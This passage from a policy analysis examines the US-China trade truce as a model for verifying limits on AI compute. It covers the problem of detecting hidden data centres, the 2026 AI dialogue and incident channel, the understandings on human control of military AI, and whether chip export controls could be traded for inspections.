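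Each side can also hurt the other quickly. The Straits Times reports that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite. NDTV reports that China's 2025 rare-earth controls caused shortages at American car manufacturers within weeks, which helped persuade Trump to negotiate. The United States can restrict access to its consumer market, aircraft and chip technology. On 24 November, the day of the mineral extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines said it had agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, partly meeting a pledge from the May summit.

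Politics may explain as much as the design of the deal. Xi faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, which gives him reason to want calm abroad. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Chinese officials attribute the latest curbs to divisions within the US administration and so want to protect their relationship with the president. A truce that depends on the two leaders' relationship may not last after they leave office. *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026) argues that neither country has done anything to build mutual assurances and that both are using the pause to prepare for the next round.

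### Why hidden compute would be a harder case

When China holds back magnets, American factories run short and their managers complain, so the government learns of the violation at no cost. If either country trained a forbidden model at an undeclared site, no shortage would alert the other. Inspectors, sensors and spies would have to do the monitoring that companies do under the truce.

The injured side could also do less about it afterwards. A government can match a tariff within days, and a mineral ban gives the other side a reason to reverse course because lifting the ban ends the damage. But a data centre small enough for satellites to miss could finish a forbidden training run within weeks. Restoring the ban on gallium would punish the country responsible but would not remove the model. If the model gave its owner a large military or economic advantage, the threat of a mineral shortage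 might not have deterred the run.

Rare-earth licensing is the closest thing in the truce to a hidden limit. American officials can see that shipments are low but not how Chinese officials decide on applications, and low shipments may also reflect weak demand or earlier stockpiling. A cartel member has the same difficulty interpreting a low price. The dispute over shipments began under the Geneva truce and was still unresolved after the Washington summit in September 2026. Disagreements about published rules have been easier to define.

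The two governments have lived with an unresolved suspicion for 16 months or more without giving up the wider deal, which is somewhat encouraging because it shows that ambiguous evidence does not always lead to a breakdown. But they could tolerate the uncertainty because a shortage of magnets costs money and manufacturers can eventually look for other suppliers. A government that suspected a rival of building a decisive lead in AI would be under far more pressure to act before it was sure.

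### What the AI talks have produced

At the Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue. Its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange was planned for November. The White House's version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

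Neither version limits AI, requires any disclosure or provides a means of verification. The Greek technology magazine InfoCom notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

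The channel could still be useful if the two states ever agreed to limit compute. Suppose American sensors detected what looked like a large training run at a Chinese site declared for inference only. The United States could ask about it before retaliating, and China could reply that the operator had just updated its software. But China would say the same thing if it were cheating. The call would therefore help only if China could support its answer with records or a site visit, and the September agreement doesn't provide for either.

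Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released the chip rule. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua also reported that Trump named superintelligence, agriculture and energy as areas for closer cooperation. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Xinhua's account does not mention chips, verification or the September dialogue.

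The American account is more specific and comes mostly from remarks to journalists the following day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Bessent says the presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese readout contains only the general statement about human control. Bessent did not mention any arrangement for checking compliance, which would be very difficult because an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

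### Whether to bargain with chip controls

To get a verified limit on compute, the United States would need China to admit inspectors or accept monitoring devices. Relaxing chip controls is one of the few things the United States could offer in return, but whether it should is disputed.

The Trump administration currently keeps safety talks and chip controls apart. On 20 November Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards but signalled that he would keep the restrictions on advanced chips (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Bessent likewise said that competition had nothing to do with the understanding on military AI. Trading chips for every safety concession would give China a reason to hold back cooperation that it might otherwise offer for its own protection, and American critics could attack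 even an incident hotline as selling out. But with nothing to trade, the talks are unlikely to get beyond exchanges of views, because access to data centres is a major concession.

The case for easing controls in return for verification rests on that cost. There are precedents for this kind of deal. In the 1990s the United States lifted sanctions after China promised to follow missile export guidelines, and in 2004 it offered the prospect of easier licensing to countries that allowed end-use visits. Disputes about compliance remained after both deals, and neither required access as intrusive as checking an AI data centre would.

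Such a trade depends on what China would still want to buy. Bessent said in November that the H200 was the best chip China could obtain under licence and that Chinese customers were ordering few of them. Better chips, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking machines would be worth more to Beijing, but they are also harder to take back. If China expelled the inspectors a year after receiving the machines, it would still have them. The United States could reduce this risk by releasing goods in small batches after each successful round of inspections. Rented compute might work better still, because the supplier can cut off access at once if inspections stop. The November rule restricts rentals, but BIS can license them, so Washington could offer to relax the restriction.

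Supporters of unilateral denial see no need to risk trusting Chinese inspection arrangements, because the United States can refuse to sell chips without China's consent. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and many members of Congress want tighter enforcement. But denial gives the United States no right to inspect anything, and it works less well as China makes more of its own chips. Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own if America refuses to supply them. This is a reason to bargain early, while the controls still have value, although a government that expects to win the race soon may prefer to wait.

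Beijing objects to the controls themselves. According to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026), Xi called in Washington for the two countries to combine their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) reads China's diplomacy in May as an attempt to buy time and head off new export controls. China has treated chips mainly as a trade issue, to which it can respond with minerals, and has discussed AI safety only in general terms. It has not publicly offered inspections in exchange for chips. Its order that state-funded data centres use Chinese chips suggests it does not want to depend on American chips that Washington could cut off again.

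China may also suspect that a limit would keep it in second place. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China makes a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. Trump has called for arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China, and China usually answers that its arsenal is too small for such talks to be fair. An equal cap on compute would partly meet that objection, but if the cap were below what American companies already have, they would have to switch off chips while China was still allowed to add them.
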